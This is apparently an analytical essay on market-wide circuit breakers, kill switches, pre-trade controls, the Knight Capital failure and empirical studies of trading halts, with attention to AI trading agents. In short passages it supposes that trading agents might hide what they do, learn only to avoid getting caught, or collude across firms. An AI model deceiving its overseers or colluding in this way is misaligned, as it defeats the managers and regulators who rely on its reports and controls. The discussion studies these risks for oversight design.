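The model also leaves out the problem that Greenwald and Stein thought a halt could solve, which is that investors don't know the price at which their orders will fill. Chen and colleagues' account probably fits better when the index has fallen 7% but orders are still filling normally, and Greenwald and Stein's probably fits better when orders are queueing and buyers have withdrawn.

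Traders can also rush to sell when there is no circuit breaker, because they may fear that buyers will be scarce later and want to sell before everyone else. Bongaerts, De Luca and Van Achter modelled this kind of run in *Circuit breakers and market runs* (2024) and showed that a well-set breaker can prevent it, although one that is too tight may encourage early selling. Magnani and Munro tested the idea in a laboratory with human investors in *Dynamic Runs and Circuit Breakers* (2018), and found that breakers helped when investors had good information but could backfire when it was poor. This fits the earlier auction example, where the benefit of a halt disappeared once buyers became less sure of a share's value.

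### When a halt leaves investors better off

More volatile prices do not necessarily make investors worse off. The 2017 draft's introduction described only a loss of welfare, because a halt stops people from sharing risk. In the published article, a circuit breaker can raise or lower overall welfare, depending on how much of the trading is risk sharing and how much is irrational speculation.

Suppose an insurer has just paid for storm damage and can no longer afford to hold so many shares, while a pension fund has plenty of cash. If the insurer sells to the fund, the shares move to an investor better able to bear a loss. A halt delays that trade and hurts both.

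An investor who keeps selling because of a mistaken belief about a company loses money, on average, to people who know better, and both sides take on unnecessary risk. In the model, investors with wrong beliefs end the day with a larger average share of the wealth when a breaker has closed the market, because they had less time to lose it. The breaker also limits the losses of optimists who have borrowed when prices fall steeply.

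If many AI agents are selling because of the same forged press release, a halt may still do good by interrupting a shared mistake, even if the price falls further as the halt approaches. If the agents are moving shares from indebted funds to funds with cash, the same halt does harm. Exchange staff see only the orders, so they cannot tell the two cases apart.

### Agents that know the rule

None of these models includes AI agents, so any conclusion about such agents is an inference from the theory. Suppose the sellers are AI agents that know the threshold and estimate the chance of a halt exactly.

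The investors in Chen and colleagues' model already do this, so agents would not strengthen the effect in the model, but they might make real markets behave more like the model. Some human traders forget the threshold, misjudge the odds or are busy with something else. These lapses may weaken the magnet effect, and agents would remove that protection.

AI agents could also bunch the selling together. With the index at 940, human fund managers might put the chance of a halt anywhere between 10% and 70%, so they would sell at different times. If 100 funds used the same agent and had the same costs, all their agents would estimate the chance at 36% and wait. Once a rise in volatility took the estimate above 40%, all of them would sell within seconds or minutes. An agent that expected this would try to sell at 39%, and another might try at 38%. This race to sell first has limits, because selling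 at once costs $800,000 more in the example than selling gradually without a halt, and buyers with no debt can profit when forced sales push prices too low.

Accurate estimates of the chance of a halt could also calm the market. A frightened manager who thinks a halt is 60% likely, when the true figure is 20%, sells for no good reason, and an accurate agent would not. The owner's debts and deadlines make an early sale worthwhile, so an agent that manages savings with no borrowed money has little reason to rush, however well it forecasts halts. Agents might all decide not to rush, and copying one another would then steady the market.

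Evidence from earlier automated trading gives little support to the view that pauses provoke selling. *Is There a Magnet Effect of Rule-Based Circuit Breakers*, a study of 3,271 automatic halts on two large European trading venues, found no magnet effect. Trading slowed and volatility eased as prices approached the thresholds, whether high-frequency traders were more or less active. Those halts were brief, and the algorithms did not plan a whole sale the way an agent might, so the finding may not carry over to a market-wide halt. Experiments with AI traders can test more directly whether agents sell ahead of a pause.

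The magnet effect would mostly affect human oversight through timing. If agents sell to beat a halt, people get their 15 minutes only after the agents have finished selling. A risk manager who opens the log might find that the agent sold to avoid being locked in, and that explanation would be accurate and the decision sensible. The manager would have no fault in the agent to correct, because the halt rule and the fund's debts caused the selling, but could still use the time to reduce the debt or change the agent's instructions. A halt that made prices worse can also give people time to find an unrelated error they would otherwise have missed.

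### Designing around the rush

A wider threshold is the simplest remedy. With daily volatility of 3%, a random walk falls 5% below the previous close on about one day in 11, and 7% below it on about one day in 64, before counting any magnet effect. Hui Chen, who helped develop the model, told Vereckey in *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers* that regulators should set the threshold according to a market's normal volatility, so China would need a wider one than the US. The drawback is that people get no pause until prices have fallen further, and an agent with a serious fault can do a lot of damage between a 5% fall and a 10% one.

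Chen also advised against relying on price alone and suggested looking for direct signs that the market has stopped working. That would avoid halts that merely interrupt a reaction to bad news, but somebody would have to diagnose the problem first, which a price trigger doesn't require. Bongaerts and colleagues' design has a similar drawback. Their breaker would be strictest when a run was likely to do the most harm, so somebody would have to keep estimating how likely buyers are to be scarce now and later.

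*Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* (Lera, Sornette and Ulmann, 2019) proposed halting trading when volatility, rather than the price, reaches a set level. In its model, investors' expectations of a halt affect the price, so a price trigger pulls the price towards it, while a volatility trigger reduces the extra volatility. With a volatility trigger, sellers do not have to trade before the price reaches a fixed level. Such a trigger could also have halted trading after the false tariff post of April 2025, which did not set off the 7% rule.

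A volatility trigger can miss a steady fall, which can lower prices a lot while volatility, measured over a few minutes, stays moderate. It can also stop trading when real news justifies large swings. Eugene Fama argued in 1989 that volatility is not harmful in itself if it comes from reasonable changes of mind about what companies are worth, according to *Stock market circuit breakers*, Subrahmanyam's review for the UK government. Agents can also calculate volatility as easily as they can read a price, so if they learned that heavy selling brought a halt closer, some might still try to sell before it.

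The exchange could also keep the threshold secret. Suppose it picks a level at random between 910 and 950. With the index at 931 and still trading, the fund in the earlier example would put the chance of a halt within the hour at about 41% instead of 93%, and would be almost indifferent between waiting and selling at once. With the index at 950, it would put the chance at about 22% instead of 7%. Secrecy makes a sudden rush less likely because it spreads the fear of a halt over a wider range of prices, but it also worries some traders who would otherwise have felt safe.

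The theoretical case for random halts comes from a different problem. Subrahmanyam (1997), in *The ex ante effects of trade halting rules on informed trading strategies*, considered traders with private information who fear that their own orders will trigger a halt. These traders place smaller orders, which gives dealers more reason to suspect that any small order comes from someone better informed, so dealers give all small investors worse prices. Making the halt less predictable reduces this effect. That does not prove that it would also stop indebted funds from rushing to sell. In the European study, trading slowed near the thresholds whether or not the venue disclosed them.

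Secrecy also makes it harder for investors to plan for a halt, which was the Brady task force's reason for wanting published rules. A firm can't easily test its agents against a threshold it doesn't know. If the exchange reused a hidden threshold, agents could estimate it from past halts, and the firms with the most data would learn it first.

A fund loses less when it is caught in a shorter halt. If a shorter halt would cost the fund $800,000 instead of $2 million, selling everything at once would never be cheaper than waiting, even if the halt were certain. Chen and colleagues' result also supports shorter halts, since investors who expect to trade again soon have less reason to pay off their debts. Even a halt of a few seconds could end in the auction that Greenwald and Stein wanted.

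Shortening the halt damages human oversight more than the other changes do, because the wait that frightens sellers also gives people time to investigate. In a five-minute halt, a risk manager in charge of eight agents would have less than 40 seconds to investigate each one.

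## The case for stopping the faulty trader, not the market

A long market halt gives traders a reason to sell before it begins, while a short one leaves little time to investigate. One way to avoid both problems is to keep the market open and stop only the trader whose system has gone wrong. Other traders then have no reason to sell early, and the faulty system can stay off for as long as its owner needs to find the fault, even if that takes a week.

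Supporters of this approach point out that a market-wide halt comes late, because prices across the market must first fall by a set amount. It also stops sound traders, including those who would have bought what the faulty system was selling. And it doesn't show which of several thousand systems caused the fall.

### Between the agent and the exchange

Suppose a fund tells an AI agent to sell $20 million of its bank shares during the day. The fund or its broker checks each of the agent's orders against fixed limits before it reaches an exchange. A price limit might reject any order to sell at more than 3% below the best bid, and a size limit might reject any order above $1 million.

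An exposure limit applies to the total of completed trades and orders still waiting at exchanges. Suppose the fund has capped the day's sales at $25 million, and the agent has sold $18 million and has another $5 million of orders waiting. The check will reject a new order to sell $3 million. A check that ignored the waiting orders would let it through, and the fund could end the day having sold $26 million.

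These pre-trade controls take a tiny fraction of a second, but they can't catch a bad decision that stays within the limits. If the agent sells $20 million of bank shares because of a forged press release, every order passes.

The trading program can also have its own limits. A stop limit halts its trading or closes its positions once it has lost a set amount, such as $500,000 in a day. Limits inside the program can use information that the outside checks lack, such as how inaccurate the program's recent forecasts have been. But they fail if the code that counts losses is faulty. In an agent built on a language model, a limit that exists only in the written instructions is even weaker, because the agent may misread it.

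The firm's kill switch is for cases where no order has breached a limit but a person thinks something is wrong. It can't undo completed trades, so the firm may still hold shares it never wanted, or only one half of a hedge, and someone then has to decide what to do with those positions.

If the firm doesn't act, its broker can close its trading connection, and an exchange can cancel its orders and refuse more. Both know less than the firm. The broker can't see orders the firm sends through a second broker, and the exchange sees only its own market. To either of them, a broken agent may look much like a pension fund selling for a good reason. They have reason to hesitate, because cutting off a sound client during a crash could ruin that client.

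### What the rules require

The main US rule on these controls is Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, which the SEC adopted in November 2010. It makes brokers responsible for the controls, whether they trade for themselves or let customers trade through the broker's connection. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order against a broker that broke the rule, the controls must be reasonably designed to block orders that would exceed preset credit or capital limits, orders with a mistaken price or size, and duplicate orders. The broker must review the controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply with the rule.

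The rule sets no time limit for a person to step in. Its controls must block bad orders before they reach the market, so they have to act faster than a person could.

RTS 6, the EU's technical standard on algorithmic trading, covers people's duties in more detail. The version that took effect in January 2018 requires a firm to be able to cancel all its unfilled orders at every trading venue immediately. The trader in charge of an algorithm and a separate risk function must both monitor it in real time, with alerts that arrive within five seconds of a problem. Compliance staff must either have access to the kill switch or be able to reach someone who does at any time, so a firm breaches the rule if its only authorised person is on a flight and can't be reached.

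RTS 6 also requires a control that would suit AI agents. Once an algorithm has repeated a strategy a set number of times, the trading system must shut down automatically until a designated member of staff turns it back on. This control pauses one system, and unlike a market-wide halt, the pause ends only when a person decides to end it.

Regulators have begun to add guidance written for AI. According to Business Quarter, the Financial Stability Board now has 12 practices for responsible AI adoption, which cover management oversight, testing and incident handling. The Board cannot make law, so the practices bind firms only where national regulators adopt them.

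### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

The US market access rule had applied for about a year when a software fault at Knight Capital showed what could happen without working controls. Knight was a broker that handled roughly a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. The SEC published its findings in the 2013 order, which Knight accepted without admitting or denying the findings.

Knight used a router called SMARS to split customers' orders into smaller ones for the exchanges. It rewrote part of the router so that its customers could take part in a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors' orders, due to open on 1 August 2012. The new code reused a flag (a yes-or-no marker on an order) that had once switched on a function named Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but had left it on the servers. In 2005, it had moved the counter that signalled to Power Peg that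 an order was complete, and it never retested the function.

The router ran on eight servers. Knight installed the new code in stages from 27 July, and a technician missed one server. Nobody checked the work, and no written procedure required a check. When the market opened on 1 August, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth, the flag switched on Power Peg, which kept sending orders to the market after the customers' orders were complete.

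In about 45 minutes, Knight turned 212 small customer orders into more than four million trades in 154 stocks, or about 1,500 trades a second. It was left owning about $3.5 billion of shares in 80 companies and short about $3.15 billion in 74 others. It lost more than $460 million on these positions.

Knight had a chance to catch the fault before the regular session began. Between about 8:01 a.m. and the 9:30 opening, an internal system sent a group of staff 97 emails that named the router and gave the error as "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed the emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read such messages. The emails were a strong clue to the fault, but the 89 minutes before the regular market opened did not help oversight because nobody knew to look.

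Once trading began, senior staff saw large positions building up in an account for trades that Knight's systems could not match to customers' orders. Their monitoring screen sent no alerts, did not show the account's limit and fell behind when trading was heavy. The account also collected positions from several sources, so staff couldn't quickly tell where the large ones came from.

Engineers searched for the fault while the router kept trading. At one point they tried to fix it by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, and those servers began running Power Peg too. The engineers would have done better to disconnect the router before diagnosing the fault, but Knight had no procedure for when to do so.

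### What would have stopped it

The order points to several controls that Knight lacked or had not connected.

| Control | What Knight had | What a working version could have done |
|---|---|---|
| Second person checks new code on each server | No such requirement | Found the missed server before 1 August |
| Alerts based on the router's error messages | 97 emails that staff did not treat as alerts | Revealed the fault up to 89 minutes before the opening |
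| Comparison of orders entering and leaving the router | No adequate check | Caught the repeated orders soon after they began |
| Exposure limit that blocks orders | A $2 million limit on the account, with no power to block | Cut off the router within seconds or minutes |
| Procedure for disconnecting a faulty system | None | Ended the trading once staff saw the positions |

The exposure limit is the most useful of these because it works even if nobody foresaw the fault. Knight's unwanted positions grew by about $2.5 million a second on average, so they would have passed the account's $2 million limit almost at once. That limit might have been too tight to enforce automatically, since the account held other positions. But even a $100 million limit would have stopped the router after about 40 seconds at that pace.

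Price limits helped much less. Knight required order prices to be within 9.5% of the best price in the market, but this limit did not apply to orders that arrived before the opening for the opening auction, including these 212. A price check also can't stop a router from sending the same reasonably priced order thousands of times.

The episode lasted until Knight stopped sending the orders; no market halt ended it. A market-wide circuit breaker would have had little to respond to, because Knight was buying and selling in nearly equal amounts, so much of the effect on an index would have cancelled out. In 37 individual shares, however, the price moved by more than 10% and Knight accounted for more than half of the trading. Today's price bands might have halted some of these shares, though a share that took most of the 45 minutes to move 10% could have avoided a halt. During a five-minute halt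 in one share, the router could still have traded the other 153.

Knight's failure therefore supports using controls at the firm rather than halts, but it also shows that a rule requiring them guarantees little on its own. Knight's compliance staff had reviewed the controls and concluded that they satisfied the market access rule. The previous October, one of its trading desks had lost nearly $7.5 million because it kept using data from a weekend disaster test when trading began on Monday. Knight corrected that system but did not consider whether others could send mistaken orders. It later agreed to pay $12 million in what the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the rule. The trading loss was almost 40 times as large, so Knight's controls were inadequate even though firms already had a stronger reason than the penalty to get them right.

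Knight's fault was also easier to detect than many faults in an AI agent would be. The shares a router trades should match the shares that customers ordered, but an agent told to reduce a fund's risk has no such number to check against. Limits can fail to fully stop even a simple human error, as when Citigroup's controls blocked only part of a trader's mistaken order in 2022.

### A manager who answers for the algorithm

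Jonathan Hall, the member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee who later warned about trading agents, took up these harder cases in a May 2024 speech in Exeter, *Monsters in the deep?* (Hall, 2024). He imagined neural networks that choose and carry out their own trades. He was speaking personally and describing a possible future.

In one of the speech's examples, researchers altered a picture of a panda so slightly that people could see no difference, but a neural network labelled it a gibbon with great confidence. Hall asked whether a tiny change in market prices could flip a trading network from buying to heavy selling. A person watching would find it very hard to tell whether the network had made an error or had found something important in the prices. Even with a working kill switch, plenty of time and full authority, that person might not know whether to stop the network.

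Hall argued that because training cannot remove this unpredictability altogether, a trading algorithm needs built-in stop limits and human oversight, including a kill switch. As on a human trading desk, "the buck stops with the manager". A manager could not escape blame by showing that the model had departed from a simplified explanation of how it worked, because the firm had chosen a complex model over a simple one and would have to answer for the difference. Hall thought it less dangerous to use neural networks to search for trading ideas and more predictable programs to make the trades, as some firms already did.

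When a manager is responsible for an algorithm, they can switch it off without first proving a fault. It is enough that nobody can explain why it is selling. But managers also have to account for lost profits, and some will wait too long because the day's results show the profits lost to a needless stop but not the disasters that other stops prevented.

It is also less clear who is responsible for an agent that a customer runs through a broker. Business Quarter reports that in November 2026 the Financial Policy Committee identified unresolved questions about accountability, liability and compensation when automated transactions go wrong.

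Responsibility also does little good if the algorithm hides what it is doing. Hall suggested training algorithms to respect the regulators' rule book, using a method Anthropic, an AI company, published in 2022 for training a model to follow a written constitution. Firms would then have to test whether an algorithm gives weight to compliance itself or has only learned to avoid getting caught. A kill switch works even if the algorithm is dishonest, but a manager's decision to use it will often depend on the algorithm being honest.

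### When every agent is within its limits

The main objection to relying on firms is that agents that each act sensibly can do harm as a group, as in the example of the forty funds that sold when volatility doubled. If 200 funds each let an agent sell up to $50 million of shares a day, the same bad news could lead the agents to sell $10 billion together without any of them exceeding its limit.

Firm-level controls can even contribute to the problem. Hall noted that traders with similar stop-loss practices may all sell at the same time. If all 200 agents close their positions after a 3% loss, the limit that protects each fund adds to the losses of the others, much as portfolio insurance did in 1987.

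Hall described two ways successful algorithms could make a market less stable. An algorithm that is very good at judging what shares are worth would draw money away from human rivals. Other firms would then copy its design, and as more money followed the same strategy, they would have to borrow more to keep up their returns. Hall compared this with the hedge fund LTCM, which attracted many imitators before it nearly collapsed in 1998 and the Federal Reserve had to coordinate a rescue. An algorithm that profits from predicting other traders might instead learn that it earns most in unstable markets, and so push prices further after a shock, even though its manager might see nothing unusual on ordinary days.

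By November 2026, Hall was applying these concerns to autonomous AI agents. The dangers Jakubowski reports, such as collusion, mostly arise between firms, so a kill switch aimed at a single trader is a poor remedy. Popowicz reports that when Andrew Bailey called for an AI kill switch in September, the Financial Policy Committee was also warning that technology was making risks to financial stability more intertwined.

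Supporters of firm-level controls can reply that AI agents may turn out to be as varied as people. Hall accepted that this could happen if firms trained their agents on different data and for different time horizons, but expected the agents to grow more alike in the medium term, because investors would have little reason to fund other designs once firms had agreed on the best one.

A better reply is to test agents together before they trade. Hall wanted firms to run algorithms alongside others in simulated markets and search for the conditions that make them misbehave. A neural network does not always respond smoothly, so one that copes with price falls of 5% and 10% might still fail at 7%. The tests would have to continue after launch, since an algorithm that keeps learning can change its behaviour or forget a rule.

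The Bank of England is doing something similar in Project Logos, which uses AI agents as portfolio managers in simulated markets, according to Business Quarter. Such tests could show a firm that its agent is safe alone but dangerous when it trades alongside many others. However, a firm cannot test its agent against its rivals' agents unless the rivals share them, and they have good commercial reasons not to. A regulator might be able to require them to share. The objection is partly right, because this kind of testing depends on someone who can look across firms.

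A market-wide halt doesn't reveal the fault in a group either, but it does interrupt the selling, which no single firm can do. That is why Breeden raised the question of guardrails for the whole market.

### Switching off many agents at once

A kill switch does little harm to the market if one small trader uses it, but if many firms use theirs at the same time, they can remove the buyers that everyone else was counting on.

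Suppose 20 dealers each run an agent that stands ready to buy 2,000 shares of a company within a cent of the current price. An investor can then sell 30,000 shares and move the price by no more than a cent. Now suppose 12 of the dealers find that their agents share a faulty model update and switch those agents off. The other eight agents will buy only 16,000 shares in total near the current price, so the investor has to sell the remaining 14,000 at lower prices. The fall may then trigger the stop limits of some of the eight working agents. Each of the 12 dealers was right to stop a faulty agent, but together they removed more than half of the market's buyers within minutes.

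Narrower controls reduce this risk. Knight's faulty router accounted for about 1% of trading in listed US shares in 2012, compared with roughly 10% for the whole firm, so disconnecting the router would have removed far less liquidity than cutting off the firm. A firm can also block only orders that would increase an agent's position, while letting the agent reduce it in small steps. Or it can keep a simpler program ready to take over the agent's quotes at cautious prices. Firms need to prepare these measures in advance, because a firm that first considers them during a crash will probably use its broadest kill switch.

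If firms have switched off too many agents, halting the market may become the safer choice, because the missing buyers can return for the reopening auction. An exchange could therefore trigger a halt when a set share of the usual liquidity has disappeared, without waiting for prices to fall 7%. It would have to distinguish agents that firms have switched off from traders who have chosen not to trade, so firms would have to report each use of a kill switch as it happened.

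## What happened to prices when markets were halted

Halting a market that has lost its buyers makes sense only if prices then behave better than they would have without the halt. Economists have studied whether they do for more than thirty years and still disagree. *A survey on the magnet effect of circuit breakers in financial markets* (Sifat and Mohamad, 2020) finds mixed results that lean slightly against circuit breakers. Much of the disagreement arises because it is hard to work out what prices would have done if trading had continued.

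### Why simple comparisons mislead

Exchanges halt trading when prices are moving unusually fast, but such movement tends to slow down even without a halt. Suppose a share normally moves 0.1% a minute. After surprising news it moves 1% a minute, and the excess over its normal rate then halves every five minutes. If the exchange halts the share at the peak for five minutes, it will reopen moving about 0.55% a minute. Comparing volatility before and after would make it look as if the halt had cut volatility almost in half, even though it had no effect.

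Comparing a halted share with the same share on an ordinary day overstates how much volatility the halt caused. A share in a takeover battle, for example, will be more volatile than usual whether or not the exchange halts trading. A fair test compares price moves that led to a halt with similar moves that did not.

The magnet effect is even easier to find by mistake. Suppose an index rises one point when a fair coin lands heads and falls one point when it lands tails, and trading halts when the index first reaches 930. The index can only reach 930 from 931, and it must have reached 931 from 932, because trading would already have halted at 930. The last two moves before every halt are therefore falls, so the index seems to speed up towards the threshold even though its moves are random. A study that looks only at days with halts will find this pattern even when there is no magnet effect.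 A better study also includes days when the price came close to the threshold and turned back, and compares both kinds of day with a period when there was no threshold.

Market-wide halts are rare. The present US system and its predecessors have stopped the whole market on only five days, one in 1997 and four in 2020. Sifat and Mohamad point out that most researchers have therefore studied single shares or futures. Many early studies also used daily prices, which can't show what traders did in the last minutes before a halt.

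### Halts that officials called in New York

In *Volume, Volatility, and New York Stock Exchange Trading Halts* (1994), the economists Charles Lee, Mark Ready and Paul Seguin compared trading halts with matching "pseudo-halts", periods of the same length at the same time of day in which a share had moved just as much relative to the market but had kept trading. At the time, exchange officials decided when to halt a share, usually because news was coming or because buy and sell orders were badly out of balance.

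On the first full trading day after a halt, volume was 230% higher than after a pseudo-halt, and volatility was 50% to 115% higher. The extra volatility faded within hours, while the extra volume lasted into the third day. Both increases appeared across different kinds of halts and news.

This is some of the best evidence against halts, but shares matched by the size of their price moves may have had different kinds of news. A merger and a weak sales report might each move a share by 4%, and officials were probably more likely to halt the share with the merger. Lee and colleagues tried to allow for this by measuring how much the press had written about each share. Press coverage explained part of the difference between halted and unhalted shares, but it is a rough measure of how much there was to argue about, so some of the remaining difference may also come from the news.

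The extra trading after a halt is not necessarily a bad sign. The Brady task force wanted halts to attract buyers who don't watch the market all day, and a halt draws attention to the fact that something has happened to a share. If more people then trade and disagree about the price, both volume and volatility will rise for a while.

### The afternoon of 27 October 1997

The first halt under the US market-wide rule came in 1997, as a financial crisis in Asia was spreading to other markets. Chen and colleagues report that trading stopped from 2:36 to 3:06 p.m. after the Dow Jones index had fallen 350 points, or 4.54%. By 3:30 the index had lost another 200 points and reached the second threshold, which ended the session 30 minutes early.

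The index fell by an average of about one point a minute from the opening to the first halt, and by about eight points a minute after it. The next day it regained 337 of the 554 points it had lost, so in hindsight much of the selling looks hasty.

In *Trading strategies during circuit breakers and extreme market movements* (2004), Michael Goldstein and Kenneth Kavajecz examined how people traded on the New York Stock Exchange on those days. They found behaviour consistent with a magnet effect. They also found that many investors stopped leaving orders in the exchange's electronic order book and relied instead on floor brokers, who could judge when to trade. This left fewer visible orders to absorb the next sale.

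One afternoon of trading isn't enough to separate the effect of the halt from that of the Asian crisis. Still, the fall after 3:06 fits the theory better than the fall before 2:36, because the first halt could delay sellers by only 30 minutes, while a second could lock them in until the next morning. In Chen and colleagues' model, halts that last until the next morning do the most harm. The exchanges later replaced the point thresholds with wider percentage thresholds.

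### Four trading days in China

China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker on 1 January 2016, after its main share index, the CSI 300, fell 45% in three months the previous summer. Trading would stop for 15 minutes if the index moved 5% in either direction from the previous close, and for the rest of the day if it moved 7%. The index reached both thresholds on the first trading day and again three days later. The times below come from *Intraday price jumps, market liquidity, and the magnet effect of circuit breakers*, by Jian, Zhu and colleagues.

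| | 4 January 2016 | 7 January 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Index 5% down, 15-minute halt | 1:12 p.m. | 9:42 a.m. |
| Trading resumes | about 1:27 p.m. | about 9:57 a.m. |
| Index 7% down, market closes | 1:33 p.m. | 9:58 a.m. |

On 7 January the market was open for about 13 minutes in total. The regulator suspended the rule from the next day.

Chinese exchanges close for lunch from 11:30 a.m. to 1 p.m., so when the market fell to the first threshold on 4 January, investors had just had 90 minutes to think. The halt gave them another 15 minutes. It seems unlikely that they were selling because they lacked time to think.

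Many commentators blamed the breaker for the crash. Jian and colleagues tested this with second-by-second data on index futures from 18 December 2015 to 7 January 2016. As the index neared the threshold, a further fall did not become more likely, and volatility did not rise once they had removed price jumps, which are sudden moves too large for the current level of volatility to explain. Jumps did become more likely, especially downward ones, even after they allowed for recent returns, volatility and liquidity.

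They then repeated the test on a period without a breaker, when the index had moved far enough to trigger one. In that period, the distance to the imaginary threshold made no significant difference to the chance of a jump. This comparison helps distinguish a real magnet effect from random movement in the index, so it is stronger evidence than the timetable.

The order data also suggest how the jumps arose. As a halt came closer, more traders wanted to trade at once, but the supply of waiting orders did not change significantly. More sellers were competing for about the same number of buy orders, so prices fell in jumps.

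The breaker probably made prices fall faster and further on two bad days, but investors had other reasons to sell. China's central bank had guided the yuan lower on the morning of 7 January, and a ban on share sales by large shareholders was about to expire. Jian and colleagues write that there were no major economic shocks while the breaker was in force, which understates these pressures. Large falls also continued after the breaker ended. The Shanghai Composite, a broader index, fell 5.3% on 11 January and 6.4% on 26 January, when investors had no halt to fear.

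Wong, Kong and Li (2020), in *The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits*, studied the same two days and found that returns on both the index and individual shares accelerated towards the threshold. Individual Chinese shares also have daily price limits, and a few rose to their upper limit while the market was collapsing. By one measure, the pull of that upper limit was six times as strong once the index was within 3% of a market-wide halt. Buyers of those shares apparently hurried too, because either the price limit or a market-wide halt could shut them out. This result is hard to generalise, because the group of shares was small and it is unusual for shares to rise during a crash.

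Wang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China*, concluded that the halts delayed price discovery and increased volatility and speculation. They stressed that individual investors dominate trading in China. A market of professional funds or AI agents might respond differently to the same rule.

These papers disagree about whether prices drifted faster towards the threshold or only jumped more often, and two days of data may never be enough to settle the question. They agree that the breaker did not steady the market. Its design gave it little chance of doing so, because after the first halt a further fall of two percentage points would close the market until the next day, and the index had recently fallen that far many times.

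### March 2020

The US rule in place since 2013 has wider gaps between its thresholds, and only a 20% fall ends trading for the day. Its first real test came as the coronavirus spread.

| Date in 2020 | Time of the 7% halt | S&P 500 at the close | Next session |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34 a.m. | 7.6% down | 4.9% up |
| 12 March | 9:35 a.m. | 9.5% down | 9.3% up |
| 16 March | 9:30 a.m. | 12.0% down | 6.0% up |
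| 18 March | 12:56 p.m. | 5.2% down | 0.5% up |

On three of the four days, the index closed below the level at which the halt began, but it never reached the second threshold of 13%. In 1997 and in China, by contrast, prices hit the second threshold within half an hour of trading after hitting the first.

A working group of exchanges and other market firms reported on these halts in March 2021. It concluded that the rule had worked as intended and calmed the market without causing harm, and found no significant magnet effect. It recommended keeping the thresholds and the 15-minute halt length. The exchanges had designed the rule and wanted to make it permanent, so they were not neutral judges. The group observed calmer trading after the halts, but a before-and-after comparison can't show whether trading would have calmed without them.

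Markets outside the US also halted in the same weeks. *The Magnet Effect of Price Limits* (Dong, Chen and colleagues, 2024) studied nine halts in six countries and fitted a curve to trading before each one. Returns sped up substantially before the limit, and traders behaved more and more alike, which contradicts the working group. But in most of the nine cases, trading volume fell in the same period and the market became more stable.

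If investors had been hurrying to sell before a halt, volume should have risen, as it does in Chen and colleagues' model. Instead, volume fell along with prices, which looks more like buyers stepping back. And because all nine cases ended in a halt, some acceleration would appear even if prices moved at random. Dong and colleagues also reproduced the pattern in a simulated market whose traders follow simple rules. This shows that a magnet effect could produce the pattern, but not that it did.

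The timing of the US halts makes them poor evidence for either side. On 9, 12 and 16 March, bad news had arrived while the market was closed, and the index fell 7% within six minutes of the opening, taking only about a second on 16 March. Hardly anyone would have had time to see the index nearing the threshold and sell before the halt. The market traded for hours before the halt only on 18 March, and one day is not enough to settle the matter.

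Chen and colleagues could test their model despite this shortage of halts. It predicts effects whenever prices approach a threshold, whether or not they reach it, so the tests could include all the days when S&P 500 futures fell some way and recovered. They found broad support for the model's predictions.

The distance to the threshold also measures how far prices have fallen since the previous close, which makes the effects of the two hard to separate. Stock markets become more volatile after falls even without a circuit breaker, partly because indebted companies become riskier as their shares lose value. To show that the threshold itself adds to volatility, a study has to find that a 5% fall raises volatility more when the halt is at 7% than when it is at 10%. Changes in the US rule help somewhat, but the thresholds have changed only a few times, and much else about trading changed as well.

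### Automatic halts in single shares

Researchers have much more data on halts in single shares. The European study of 3,271 automatic halts found no magnet effect, and with that many halts, the result is hard to attribute to two unusual days. *Market impacts of circuit breakers* (2020), from the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's markets regulator, found that prices were less volatile after such halts than before them, but that the gap between the best bid and the best offer was wider.

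Trading became calmer but more expensive. Some of the calm would have come without the halt. The wider gap between dealers' buying and selling prices is harder to explain without it, since that gap normally shrinks as a market settles. Dealers may have stayed cautious because they took the halt as a sign that somebody might know more than they did.

In *Prices and Price Limits* (2016), Jonathan Brogaard and Kevin Roshak found that US price bands made extreme price moves rarer and less severe. Their test was unusually good because the exchanges introduced the bands in stages from April 2013. For some months, shares with bands traded alongside similar shares without them, in the same market and exposed to the same news.

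Part of this result is automatic, because a band that forbids trades more than 5% from the recent average will reduce the number of such trades. But a strong magnet effect would have pushed more shares to the edges of their bands and made large moves more common, and that did not happen. The staged introduction also removes most of the doubt that bad days create in the other studies, because both groups had the same bad days.

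The approach worked less well when hundreds of securities reached their price bands together. On 24 August 2015, after a sharp fall in Chinese shares, the S&P 500 dropped more than 5% within minutes of the opening, which was not enough to trigger a market-wide halt. But SEC staff counted 1,278 halts in individual securities that day, across 471 shares and exchange-traded products.

Most of the halts were in exchange-traded funds, which hold a collection of shares and trade like a single share. Dealers keep a fund's price close to the value of its holdings. When the fund is cheaper, they buy it and sell the shares it holds. That morning, many of those shares had not opened or were halted, so dealers could neither value the holdings nor sell them. They withdrew, leaving almost no buyers for the funds. One large fund that tracks the S&P 500 briefly traded about 26% below its previous close while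 the index was down about 5%.

The halts then hindered the recovery. Each halted security had to reopen with an auction, and its rebounding price could then hit the top of a new band and trigger another halt. Affected securities were halted almost three times each on average. A halt can therefore steady one share while unsettling the prices that depend on it, much as Subrahmanyam's model of linked markets predicts. The present rules for reopening auctions are largely a response to that morning.

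The two findings can both be right, because Brogaard and Roshak measured the effect of the bands on mostly ordinary days, while August 2015 shows how the bands work when prices fall across the market. If AI agents made many shares move together more often, days of market-wide falls would matter more than they have so far.

### South Korea in 2026

South Korea has recently had more market-wide halts than any other large market. Trading stops for 20 minutes when its KOSPI index falls by at least 8% and stays down that much for a minute. Further halts follow at 15% and 20%, and the 20% halt ends trading for the day. According to *금융위기보다 더 흔들린 증시…사이드카 '역대 최다' 무슨 일* (최, 2026), the exchange used the rule 11 times between 2000 and 1 July 2026, including five times in 2026. The first two halts of 2026 were on 4 and 9 March, and the rest so far came after the start of June.

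| Date in 2026 | Start of halt | Reported reason | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 June | soon after opening | Fall in US chip shares, fear of higher US interest rates | – |
| 23 June | 2:33 p.m. | Profit-taking in chip shares | Closed 9.99% down |
| 26 June | 12:10 p.m. | Profit-taking in technology shares | Closed more than 5% down |
| 7 July | 1:51 p.m. | – | Closed 4.91% down |
| 13 July | 1:28 p.m. | US and Iranian strikes | – |
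| 28 July | 10:13 a.m. | – | Another halt the next day |
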